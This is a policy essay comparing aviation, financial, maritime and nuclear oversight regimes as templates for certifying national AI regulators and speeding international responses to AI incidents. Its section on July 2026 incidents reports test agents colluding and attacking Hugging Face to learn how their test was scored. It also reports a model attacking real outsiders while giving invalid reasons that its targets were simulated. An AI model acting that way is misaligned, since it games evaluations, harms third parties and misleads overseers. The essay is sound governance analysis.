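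### How the aviation agency raises a safety concern

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, has audited national aviation regulators, not airlines, since 1999. According to ICAO's *USOAP Continuous Monitoring Approach (CMA) Workshop* (2023), its auditors used a standard list of 790 questions on matters from the wording of the aviation law to the training of inspectors. They mark an answer unsatisfactory if the regulator cannot produce enough evidence for it, a method summed up in the workshop slides as "Show me".

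A country's score is the share of applicable questions with satisfactory answers. The average was 68.67% at the end of 2024, up from 62.47% ten years earlier, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. ICAO issues a separate finding for each unsatisfactory answer and closes it after checking evidence that the country has fixed the problem.

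A more serious result is a "significant safety concern", which ICAO raises when a country lets an airline, airport or other licence holder keep operating below minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO's staff can raise one during an audit, on a follow-up visit, or after a written request for information. Countries must answer these requests by a set date, and a late or incomplete answer can become a finding or even a safety concern. Syria kept the IAEA waiting for almost three years. Under a rule like ICAO's, its failure to answer would have counted against it from the first missed deadline.

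ICAO gives the technical details to the country's regulator and to all other members, which decide for themselves whether to restrict flights. The country must report regularly on its progress, and ICAO can send a team to check the corrections. ICAO words the public notice mildly, explaining that the concern "does not necessarily indicate a particular safety deficiency" in the country's airlines, only that the government's oversight is insufficient.

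Governments accepted this publicity gradually. The first assessments, in 1997, were voluntary and confidential. ICAO began notifying all members of safety concerns in 2006 but did not make unresolved ones public until 2014. It still shares its separate aviation security audits only with member states, on a secure website (described in ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*). AI audits would probably need a similar arrangement for weaknesses that an attacker could use.

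ICAO sets the time limits in its audit manual and in an agreement with each country. An earlier edition of the *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* commits ICAO to respecting a country's "decision-making powers" over how it corrects a deficiency. ICAO can therefore publish a warning on schedule, but it cannot order the country to correct the deficiency.

Thailand went through the whole sequence. ICAO audited its regulator in January 2015, and the regulator met only 21 of 100 criteria, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*. Thailand had 90 days to resolve the resulting concern before it became public, and missed the 18 June deadline. ICAO withdrew the concern on 6 October 2017, after Thailand had set up a new regulator with help from British advisers.

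Other governments each decided for themselves how to respond. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights even before the warning became public. In December 2015 the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, but the European Union did not put any Thai airline on its list of banned carriers. The United States did not restore the rating until April 2025, more than seven years after ICAO had closed the case. Losing an AI certificate could have equally uneven effects unless members agreed in advance on what they would have to do in response.

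### The grey and black lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of about 40 members that the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards for combating money laundering and terrorist financing. Its main tool is the mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries review a member's system. Under FATF (2022) procedures, they assess whether the necessary laws exist and, separately, whether the system works in practice. The country must show that it complies. All members then discuss the report at a plenary meeting, which normally covers two or three countries.

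Countries with the worst results face a closer review. In the previous round of evaluations, for example, a country faced this review if its laws failed to meet, or only partly met, at least 20 of the 40 standards. According to AML Intelligence, such a country now gets a year to improve from the publication of its evaluation. If serious gaps remain, officials from other countries draft an action plan with it. The government makes a high-level political commitment to carry out the plan, and the country goes on the grey list.

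According to FIA (2025), a guide from Uganda's financial intelligence agency, the country then reports regularly on its progress. When it has finished the plan, inspectors visit to check, and the plenary decides by consensus whether to remove the country from the list. Countries in less serious cases get three years to correct their deficiencies. According to FATF (2022), those that fail will then "automatically face a range of measures".

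Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but foreign banks usually respond with extra checks that make payments slower and more expensive. The black list is for the most dangerous cases. FATF asks all countries to apply stricter checks to blacklisted countries and, in the most serious cases, to take countermeasures such as limiting business with their banks.

By October 2022 FATF had publicly named 98 countries and territories, and 72 of them had made the required reforms and been removed from its lists. Three years later 20 were on the grey list and three (North Korea, Iran and Myanmar) were on the black list. The table shows how long seven countries spent on the grey list. Politicsweb's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 22-24 February 2023* (2023) covers the meeting at which FATF removed Cambodia and Morocco from the grey list and added South Africa.

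| Country | Grey-listed | Removed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | June 2018 | October 2022 | 52 |
| Cambodia | February 2019 | February 2023 | 48 |
| Uganda | February 2020 | February 2024 | 48 |
| Morocco | February 2021 | February 2023 | 24 |
| Turkey | October 2021 | June 2024 | 32 |
| United Arab Emirates | March 2022 | February 2024 | 23 |
| South Africa | February 2023 | October 2025 | 32 |

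The median is 32 months, but the table leaves out countries still on the list, some of which have been there much longer.

FinIntegrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026), a guide for banks and other companies, describes the evaluations as "rigorous, technical, and apolitical" by design. The evaluations may fit that description, but the listings are more political, because the plenary needs consensus and governments have allies. In February 2018 China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey held up a proposal to grey-list Pakistan until China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections. A numerical threshold does not remove the politics either. In 2022 FATF's members rejected a proposal to lower the threshold for closer scrutiny, a change that might have brought some major economies within reach of the grey list.

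### Ship inspections and the four models compared

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits governments on how well they regulate the ships that fly their flag. The audits have been compulsory since 2016 and take place about every seven years. The IMO cannot punish a government that regulates badly, but other countries' ports can detain its ships or turn them away. Port authorities in Europe and the North Atlantic also rank flags on white, grey and black lists, mainly by how often inspectors have detained their ships over the past three years. An AI agency could similarly rank national regulators, partly by what their companies' models did abroad.

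| | Who assesses | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO safety concern | ICAO's auditors | ICAO's staff | Each country decides whether to restrict flights |
| FATF lists | Experts from other countries | All members, by consensus | Banks and governments add checks |
| IMO audit | Auditors from other countries | Nobody passes or fails the country | Ports may detain or refuse ships |
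| Trager and colleagues | The certification body | Not specified | Members refuse AI products and may withhold chips |

ICAO's arrangement looks like the best starting point for certification. Its staff can raise a concern without a vote because the concern doesn't oblige any government to act. Under the stronger version of the AI proposal, losing a certificate would trigger trade bans in every member country, and governments would be much less willing to leave that decision to officials.

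### From breach to inadequate oversight

The IAEA's Board has to decide, yes or no, whether a state has broken its agreement. An auditor assessing whether a regulator is good enough at its job can give a score, such as 65%, and a list of things to fix, without anyone having to establish whether the government meant to cheat.

In 2004, the Board struggled with South Korea's undeclared nuclear experiments. An auditor would have noted that scientists had enriched uranium without the regulator stopping or reporting it, and would have asked for better controls over laboratories. South Korea could have accepted that without campaigning to avoid referral to the Security Council, and Iran could not have complained of a double standard if both countries had faced the same questions.

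A less accusatory process also makes it easier for other countries to help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train aviation officials, and ICAO later declared its safety concern about the country resolved. Few governments would send staff to help a state that the IAEA's Board had just found in noncompliance.

Each importing country imposes the consequences under its own law, so no permanent member of the Security Council can veto them. Trager and colleagues call referral to the Council "highly politicized" and think AI needs faster responses. They also expect leading AI countries to accept audits of their regulators more readily than foreign inspections of their best companies, because a regulator would keep technical secrets inside the country.

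Trager and colleagues cite two trends as evidence that such systems work. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries that complied with FATF's standards rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Both trends are encouraging, but aircraft also became far more reliable. A country can pass good laws and still catch few criminals, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has declined.

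Certification also only postpones the yes-or-no decision. A country still loses its certificate if it scores below some threshold, and a government that falls just short will argue over individual assessment questions as hard as it would have argued over the word "noncompliance".

### The MH17 decision

ICAO is much slower when it has to judge a state's conduct. On 17 July 2014, a surface-to-air missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The Netherlands and Australia brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council, a body of 36 governments, in March 2022. The Council found Russia responsible on 12 May 2025, as the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) reports. The UK Government's *MH17* (2025) says a "clear majority" found that Russia had broken the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

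The Council took 38 months to reach this decision. It is not responsible for the years before 2022, when nobody had asked it to rule, but it had enough evidence for most of the 38 months. According to Gwara Media (2025), a Dutch court convicted three men over the attack in November 2022 and found that Russia had controlled the separatist territory involved. The Council still had to consider written submissions and hold hearings over several sessions, and Russia stopped taking part in the summer of 2024. ICAO announced the result before the Council had issued its reasons.

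The Netherlands and Australia wanted the ICAO Council to order Russia to negotiate with them, according to the Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17*. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September. The French Foreign Ministry's *ICAO* (2025) noted that the Council had never gone this far in such a case in the organisation's roughly 80 years.

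ICAO's auditors had dealt with Russia much faster on another matter. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia put hundreds of leased foreign aircraft on its own register while they were still registered abroad, which left it unclear who was responsible for their safety. By that September ICAO had published a significant safety concern about Russia. The auditors could act within months because they did not have to decide whether Russia had stolen the aircraft, though the comparison is a little unfair because a dispute between governments requires hearings and an audit does not.

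The warning had little visible effect. Western countries had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines, and Turkey and the Gulf states kept accepting those airlines' flights.

### What the audits would miss

Audits are slow and infrequent. ICAO carried out about 42 between 2022 and 2024, including six that covered only selected areas, and postponed ten activities at the countries' request. At that pace it would need almost 14 years to audit every member once. FATF aims to evaluate each country every six years. It published its evaluation of South Africa in October 2021 and removed the country from the grey list four years later. AI developers release new models every few months, so a regulator could be certified for how it supervised systems that are no longer in use.

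Some regulators also get worse over time. Among countries that ICAO audited more than once between 2014 and 2024, 50 improved and 39 declined, by an average of about 15 points. A certificate should therefore expire after perhaps two years unless the organisation renews it, and a serious incident should prompt a new audit at once.

The second weakness, which is harder to repair, is that Trager and colleagues cover only civilian AI. They leave out systems built under a government's direct authority for its armed forces or intelligence services, arguing that private companies lead the field and that military agreements take longer. Starting with civilian AI is reasonable, but a government could comply fully with the civilian standards while training a dangerous model in a secret military data centre, and its regulator might have no legal right to know that the data centre existed.

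National laws already contain this gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it studied, with the EU's AI Act as the clearest example. Governments often regulate this work through unpublished rules, and the absence of these rules from the public record "cannot be distinguished from non-existence". Auditors would therefore struggle to tell whether such rules exist. The organisation could narrow the gap by tracking who owns advanced chips, as Trager and colleagues suggest. If a country had imported 100,000 chips and its regulator could account for only 70,000, the auditors could at least ask about the rest.

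Some countries are also too important for the others to shut out. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, but through 2025 its members did not agree to blacklist Russia, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. Aviation offers a more hopeful example. The United States downgraded India's safety rating in January 2014 and restored it in April 2015, after India had hired more inspectors. But the downgrade only stopped Indian airlines from adding American routes and let existing flights continue, so the United States could apply pressure with little harm to itself.

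A ban on American AI would be far more expensive. Companies around the world use it to write software, design products and answer customers, so a member that enforced the rule strictly would have to refuse many of its imports. China would be nearly as hard to exclude, because so many goods come from its factories. The threat would work best against middle-sized countries that want to sell AI abroad, such as the Gulf states.

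Customs officers would also have trouble applying the ban. They can turn away an aircraft, but they cannot tell by inspecting a car which AI model helped design its brakes, and anyone can download an openly released model from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Members could more realistically ban direct sales of AI services and withhold chips, without trying to trace AI through whole supply chains.

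### A regulator that missed an incident

Suppose a medium-sized country has one large AI developer and a certified regulator. An AI agent that the developer runs breaks into hospital computers in a neighbouring country. The developer reports this two days later, but the regulator files the report as a routine fault and does nothing. The timetable below uses ICAO's 90-day wait before publication and FATF's one-year observation period. The other intervals are guesses.

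| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent breaks into the hospitals' computers |
| 60 | The neighbour traces the attack and complains to the certifying organisation |
| 70 | The organisation sends the regulator questions, due in 30 days |
| 100 | The regulator's answer leaves out the company's report |
| 130 | Auditors arrive |
| 150 | Staff raise a serious concern and notify all members |
| 240 | The regulator has not fixed the problem, and the concern becomes public |
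| 605 | The year of observation ends, and auditors return |
| 650 | The country loses its certificate |

On the first visit, 180 of the auditors' questions apply to the country, and it answers 117 of them (65%) satisfactorily. The auditors find that the regulator has four inspectors, no written method for ranking incident reports, and no power to make a company preserve its logs. They can report these findings without proving that an official hid anything.

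A year later the regulator has 15 inspectors and a sensible procedure, and its score has risen to 80%. But the legislature has rejected the bill on preserving logs, so the regulator still could not investigate a second attack properly. An organisation that looked only at the overall score would renew the certificate. ICAO marks 212 of its 790 questions as priorities, though its overall score counts them all equally. AI standards should go further and name a few powers that a regulator must have to be certified, whatever its score.

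If the board could withdraw the certificate only by consensus, the rule FATF uses, one friendly government could block the withdrawal. A reverse vote would suit this step. The staff's recommendation would take effect after 30 days unless two thirds of the board voted to stop it. A reverse vote is easier to justify for withdrawing a certificate than for finding noncompliance, because the country has had 500 days to respond to the staff's concern and can regain the certificate by passing one law.

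The trade bans then apply to every AI company in the country, including those that had nothing to do with the attack. That is harsh, but it gives them a reason to lobby for the bill. If recovery took as long as the median in the grey-list table, they would be shut out for 32 months. The organisation could reduce the damage by letting companies keep selling if they accepted its own inspectors in the meantime.

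Other governments would not have to wait 650 days. Four days after a Russian airliner from Sharm el-Sheikh crashed in the Sinai desert in 2015, Britain stopped flights to the Egyptian resort without needing an ICAO audit first. The neighbouring country could likewise block the company's services as soon as it had traced the attack.

The hospitals might never learn why the regulator did nothing. If a minister had ordered the regulator to suppress the company's report, the auditors might record only poor filing and too few inspectors. The country could correct both and regain its certificate without anyone deciding whether its government had broken a promise to report serious incidents.

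## Testing the procedures on a fast AI case

The real case closest to the hospital break-in is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. No AI agreement was in force and no agency had the job of judging what happened. Outside investigators, a UN panel, the Security Council and the state of California each took it up on their own schedule.

### Two incidents in July 2026

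The table counts from 11 July, when the attack began according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents start attacking Hugging Face | 0 |
| 29 July | METR's investigators arrive at OpenAI | 18 |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish separate reports | 46 |
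| 21 September | The UN's scientific panel on AI publishes a brief | 72 |
| 23 September | The Security Council meets | 74 |
| 30 September | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena | 81 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 128 |

METR is an independent group that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They concluded that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how their test was scored. Hugging Face's own investigation suggested a simpler motive, getting the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two accounts differ on motive even though METR had about 1,300 transcripts to work from.

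OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, and it could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, apart from the removals noted in the report, the company removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. METR also admits that some of its drafting decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. IAEA Directors General have made similar compromises to keep a state cooperating.

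Next, the UN's panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It wrote that stopping this incident was "no assurance" that people can reliably keep AI agents under control. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

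Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated the attack mainly as a failure of the models and too little as a failure of the company's oversight. An AI agency would face the same dispute over its own reports, with more at stake, because a government can be held to a promise to supervise its companies but hardly to a promise that a model will behave as intended.

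The Security Council's meeting two days later was a briefing on the risks of the most advanced AI systems, and the Council had no case to decide. California was the first public body in the table that could compel OpenAI to hand anything over. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. California wants court orders, the surrender of any profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. A court has yet to rule on the allegations.

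The response to the second incident was faster because the organisation that ran the test could also stop it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, contained the problem within about an hour, and published its *Incident Report* on 4 August. Agents in its cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The agents had been active since 25 July, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). AISI knew of no harm they had caused.

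An explanation came only on 23 October, 87 days after the discovery. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation for AISI. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

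Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected outsiders in nine of 43 runs. AISI's summary counts 10 of 122 runs across several models, and its technical report counts 19 instances. The numbers probably differ because they cover different models and kinds of action, but a council determining how many incidents a state had failed to report would have to choose one.

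### What developers do in the same time

A company that released four models in seven weeks would, at that rate, release about ten in the 128 days between the attack and the lawsuit. Several releases can come from one long training run, so the release rate may overstate how fast the company trained models, but a report on any one of them could soon be out of date.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements, one of which would limit how quickly companies can use AI to help build better AI. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days.

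A wait like this may achieve less than it seems to. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added such a wait to a forecasting group's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Research would continue during the wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

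Still, the proposal is a useful standard for judging an agency's speed, because the head of a leading developer evidently thinks that two or three months can matter. If the wait had started with the attack on Hugging Face, a 60-day period would have ended before the UN panel published its brief, and a 90-day period before California sued.

### One undeclared training run, three procedures

Suppose an agreement bans any training run above 10²⁵ operations, and a developer secretly starts one. The comparison below depends on these assumptions:

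- The developer uses the data centre from the earlier example, with 20,000 chips that each average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The run passes the limit after about 14 days and ends after 90, at 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations.
- Power readings make the agency suspicious on the 30th day of the run. That is day 0, so training ends on day 60.
- The developer then uses the model to help build the next one and immediately starts another 90-day run. Further runs end on days 150, 240, 330 and so on.
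- The government denies that the run exists and does nothing to stop it.
- The IAEA procedure takes as long as it did with North Korea in 1992 and 1993, the quickest finding against a state that resisted.
- Under the chemical weapons timetable, another member takes 14 days to demand an inspection. The inspection then uses all the time the treaty allows, and governments act as slowly as they did over Syria.
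- Certification follows the timetable of the hospital example from the complaint onward.

| | IAEA procedure | Chemical weapons timetable | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | Site refuses inspectors | Day 19, to the site | Day 70, to the regulator |
| Technical report | Day 272 | Day 53 | Day 90, as a warning to all members |
| Finding of a breach | Day 310 | Day 145 | None |
| First penalty | None by day 317, when the Security Council first responds | Day 431, loss of voting rights | Day 590, loss of the certificate |
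| Slowest stage | 272 days before the report | 378 days after the report | 365 days of observation |
| Training runs finished by then | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row counts up to the day in the penalty row. None of the procedures stops even the first run.

The IAEA column understates how slow the procedure can be, because Syria's case and Iran's first case each took more than three years from first suspicion to finding. But it also includes time that an AI case would not need, since some of North Korea's 272 days went on laboratory analysis, which computer logs would not require. If the agency demanded access on day 14 and the council treated a refusal as the IAEA's Board did in 1993, the finding would come 51 days later, on day 65, only five days after training ended.

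Under the chemical weapons timetable, inspectors would enter the building on day 19, with 41 days of training left, but they would have no power to stop the machines. They could measure the run while it continued and deliver their final report a week before it ended. The bottleneck is the council, which on the Syrian precedent would take another 92 days to make a finding. Governments would then take another 286 days to impose a penalty.

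Certification produces a warning on day 90, earlier than either finding, because staff can issue it without a vote. The slowest step is the year that the country gets to improve. The table leaves out another advantage, which is that a regulator with the licensing powers that Trager and colleagues propose could have shut the run down under national law as soon as it learned of it, without asking any other government. In this case the regulator failed, and an audit can only help it do better next time.

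Two of the assumptions matter a great deal, and the first is the number of chips. With 100,000 chips, the developer would pass the limit in about three days and finish the same run in 18, well before anybody became suspicious. Even if the readings had alerted the agency on the first day, inspectors would have entered on day 19, a day after the run ended. The agency could then only try to control what the developer did with the finished model.

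Only somebody already inside the company could act much earlier. Amodei also proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees, and writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators would be harder to deceive than visitors, but a developer willing to hide a whole data centre from its government's treaty partners could probably hide it from the evaluators too.

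The second assumption is that the government resists. If it cooperated, it could order the developer to stop within days, and the agency's procedure would hardly matter for the run. The finding might still be slow. The IAEA's Board took 82 days to find Libya in noncompliance, even though Libya had volunteered its confession. On that schedule, a council would rule on day 82, perhaps two months after the machines had stopped, and it might well decide that no finding was necessary, as the Board did with South Korea.

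### Four ways to act sooner

In all three procedures, nobody outside the country can order a stop until the case is nearly over. At least four changes would allow an earlier order. The table assumes the agency's staff spend 14 days checking the power readings and questioning the government before the Director General acts.

| Repair | Earliest order or finding | Days of training left |
|---|---|---|
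| Council orders urgent action before a finding | Day 30 | 30 |
| Director General orders an interim measure | Day 14 | 46 |
| Technical conclusion stands if the council has not voted within 30 days | Day 83 | 0 |
| Small standing committee decides | Day 16 | 44 |

A pause would not undo the training already done. By day 14 the developer would have completed about half the run and saved copies of the partly trained model, which could already be useful. An order would therefore have to cover the use and copying of the saved model as well as the chips.

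A mistaken order to stop chips does more harm than a mistaken order to keep logs, which costs almost nothing. Stopping 20,000 chips costs about $1 million a day if each would rent for $2 an hour, and the developer falls behind its competitors. Suppose the agency watches 200 sites of this size and its power readings wrongly flag 1% of them each month. That makes 24 false alarms a year, and pausing the site for 14 days after each one would cost about $320 million a year in idle chips. The agency should therefore be quick to order a developer to preserve records, but it should require stronger evidence than a power reading before it orders a pause.

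**Urgent action by the council.** Paragraph 18 of the standard safeguards agreement lets the IAEA's Board demand urgent action before it makes a finding. In 1993 the Board passed its first resolution 16 days after Hans Blix demanded an inspection. At that pace, a council might give its order on day 30. The treaty would have to explicitly allow the council to order a pause in a run, because paragraph 18 covers only action needed for verification.

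This power also needs a penalty to enforce it. The Board applied the paragraph's wording to Iran in June 2026, but Iran still let nobody into its nuclear facilities that summer. An AI treaty could have the chip-exporting countries suspend deliveries to a state that ignored such an order.

A false alarm would be fairly rare, since a majority has to be convinced, but it would be public and would look much like a verdict. The resulting pause might also last, because governments that had voted for it would be slow to admit a mistake. A bloc of allies could capture the vote to protect its own companies and stop a rival's, a risk that already affects findings. China would object that the governments that outvoted it over Iran could halt its best laboratory before inspectors had reported anything, and the United States would object to being outvoted at all.

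**Interim measures by the Director General.** The fastest of the four repairs would let the Director General issue a temporary order. It would bind the state at once and stay in force unless three quarters of the council voted to cancel it. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same reverse vote for challenge inspections. The order should expire after perhaps 30 days unless the council votes to extend it.

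Regulators already use the mildest kind of interim measure, an order to preserve documents. When xAI's chatbot Grok was producing sexualised images of real people without their consent, the European Commission ordered the social network X to keep all its internal documents about Grok (Just Security, *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*). The Commission did not have to establish a violation before giving the order.

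One official can act on thin evidence, so this repair would produce the most false alarms. At this site, a mistaken pause lasting the full 30 days would cost about $29 million. The agency could compensate a developer whose run turned out to be lawful, which would also give the Director General a reason to be careful.

Anyone who wanted to influence these orders would need to influence only one office. A Director General who hopes for reappointment may avoid offending the governments that decide it, so a single long term would be better. A government could also supply misleading intelligence to get a rival's run stopped. A major power would object that a foreign official could shut down its most valuable machines before its diplomats had voted. The US government has already rejected centralised international control of AI, and the Chinese government is unlikely to be more willing if the site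 also does military work.

**Finding by default.** The council could keep its right to make the finding only if it voted within 30 days of the final report. After that, the Secretariat's conclusion would count as the finding. In the invented case this happens on day 83, more than three weeks after the model went into use. If inspectors wrote their report in 10 days, as suggested earlier for data centres, it would still not happen until day 63. To help with this run, the council's deadline would also have to be cut to about 14 days, which would bring the finding forward to day 47.

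The UN's scientific panel works somewhat like this, since no UN body reviews or approves its findings. It published 72 days after the attack began, quick for the UN. But governments accept the panel's independence because they don't have to act on its conclusions. They would read a draft very differently if it could become a finding of noncompliance while they were still discussing it.

A false alarm would do the most lasting damage under this rule, because a mistaken finding could lead to sanctions and would be hard to take back. The pressure would also move from the council to the experts who write the report. Formal independence does not end suspicions about who influences experts. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close ties between the UN's AI panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed.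 Whatever those ties amounted to, an accused state would use similar news coverage to attack a finding that no government had voted for.

Major powers would refuse because they could no longer protect themselves or an ally by postponing the vote. Britain, France and Germany postponed a finding on Iran for most of 684 days while they negotiated, and they would also be reluctant to give up that option. The rule might be acceptable if it covered only measurements. A conclusion that a site performed 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations could stand without a vote, but the council would still have to decide whether the government had known.

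The council could delegate urgent orders to a standing committee of five council members, who would stay on call and meet within two days. They could hear from the inspectors and the accused government and order a pause by day 16. They would probably make fewer mistakes than one official and could correct them faster than the full council.

However, three votes would be a majority, so a large country would need to win over only three governments. Choosing the members by lot would make this harder to arrange in advance, but the result would then depend on luck. If a council divided 19 to 16, as the IAEA's Board did over Iran in 2025, a randomly chosen committee of five would have a majority from the smaller side about 41% of the time.

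The United States and China would each insist on a permanent seat, and then on a veto, which would make the committee useless in the most important cases. If they had no seats, they would probably refuse to join. Excluding both the accused state and the state that complained would be fairer, but either country seems unlikely to agree to it.

These repairs work better together. On day 14, the Director General could order the developer to preserve records, which imposes little burden and is easy to reverse. The committee could decide on day 16 whether the evidence justified a pause, and the full council could confirm or lift the pause on day 30. If the alarm was false, the developer would lose two weeks. If it was real, almost half of the training would still be unfinished when the council voted, and the inspectors would have the logs they needed for a finding.

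That schedule assumes the state obeys. If it does not, an early order still has some use, because defiance of a clear order is easier to prove than a hidden training run, and the council could make a finding on the defiance alone.

### A rapid response network

Orders on day 14 are possible only if the right people know about the problem on day 0. Just Security proposes to inform them faster through a standing Rapid Response Network of national AI institutes, including those of Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, India, Canada and China. Whenever an AI harm crossed a border, members would have to exchange data about it within 24 to 48 hours.

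In the Grok episode, Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, Britain opened an investigation, France raided X's offices in Paris and California sent a cease-and-desist letter, but none of them could act for the others. xAI stopped the images only in places where they were illegal. The proposal therefore adds agreements between governments under which a warning from one regulator would legally oblige the others to act, using powers they already had. Governments could bring such agreements into force within months, without a new treaty organisation.

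This is the most practical of the proposals. It matches Sam Altman's request to the Security Council in September 2026, reported by Xinhua, for secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about new threats. That summer, other governments had no public technical account of the attack on Hugging Face for 46 days, and waited a week for AISI's report on its own incident. The network would have given them the main facts two days after an institute learned of them.

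But an institute can pass on only what it knows. If California's figures are right, OpenAI kept more than 50 incidents from the public, and a reporting duty on institutes would have revealed them only if the company also had a duty to tell its institute. AISI's case adds another difficulty, because AISI would have sent the warning and had also run the test that went wrong. It reported promptly, but other institutes in that position might not.

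False alarms would usually do little harm, because members would only exchange data, but a warning that triggered the duty to respond could get a lawful service blocked in several countries at once. Capture is a bigger concern, because the institutes answer to their governments and often depend on companies for access to models. Major powers might accept the network more easily than any of the four repairs. The United States and China have already agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and a network would not judge either of them. But the United States might not want to send China details of its companies' failures within two days, when those details could help somebody repeat the attack.

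The network would help less with the secret training run. A run harms nobody abroad while it is under way, so it would not trigger the duty to exchange data unless governments extended that duty to cover training runs. The institute best placed to notice the run would also belong to the government denying it.
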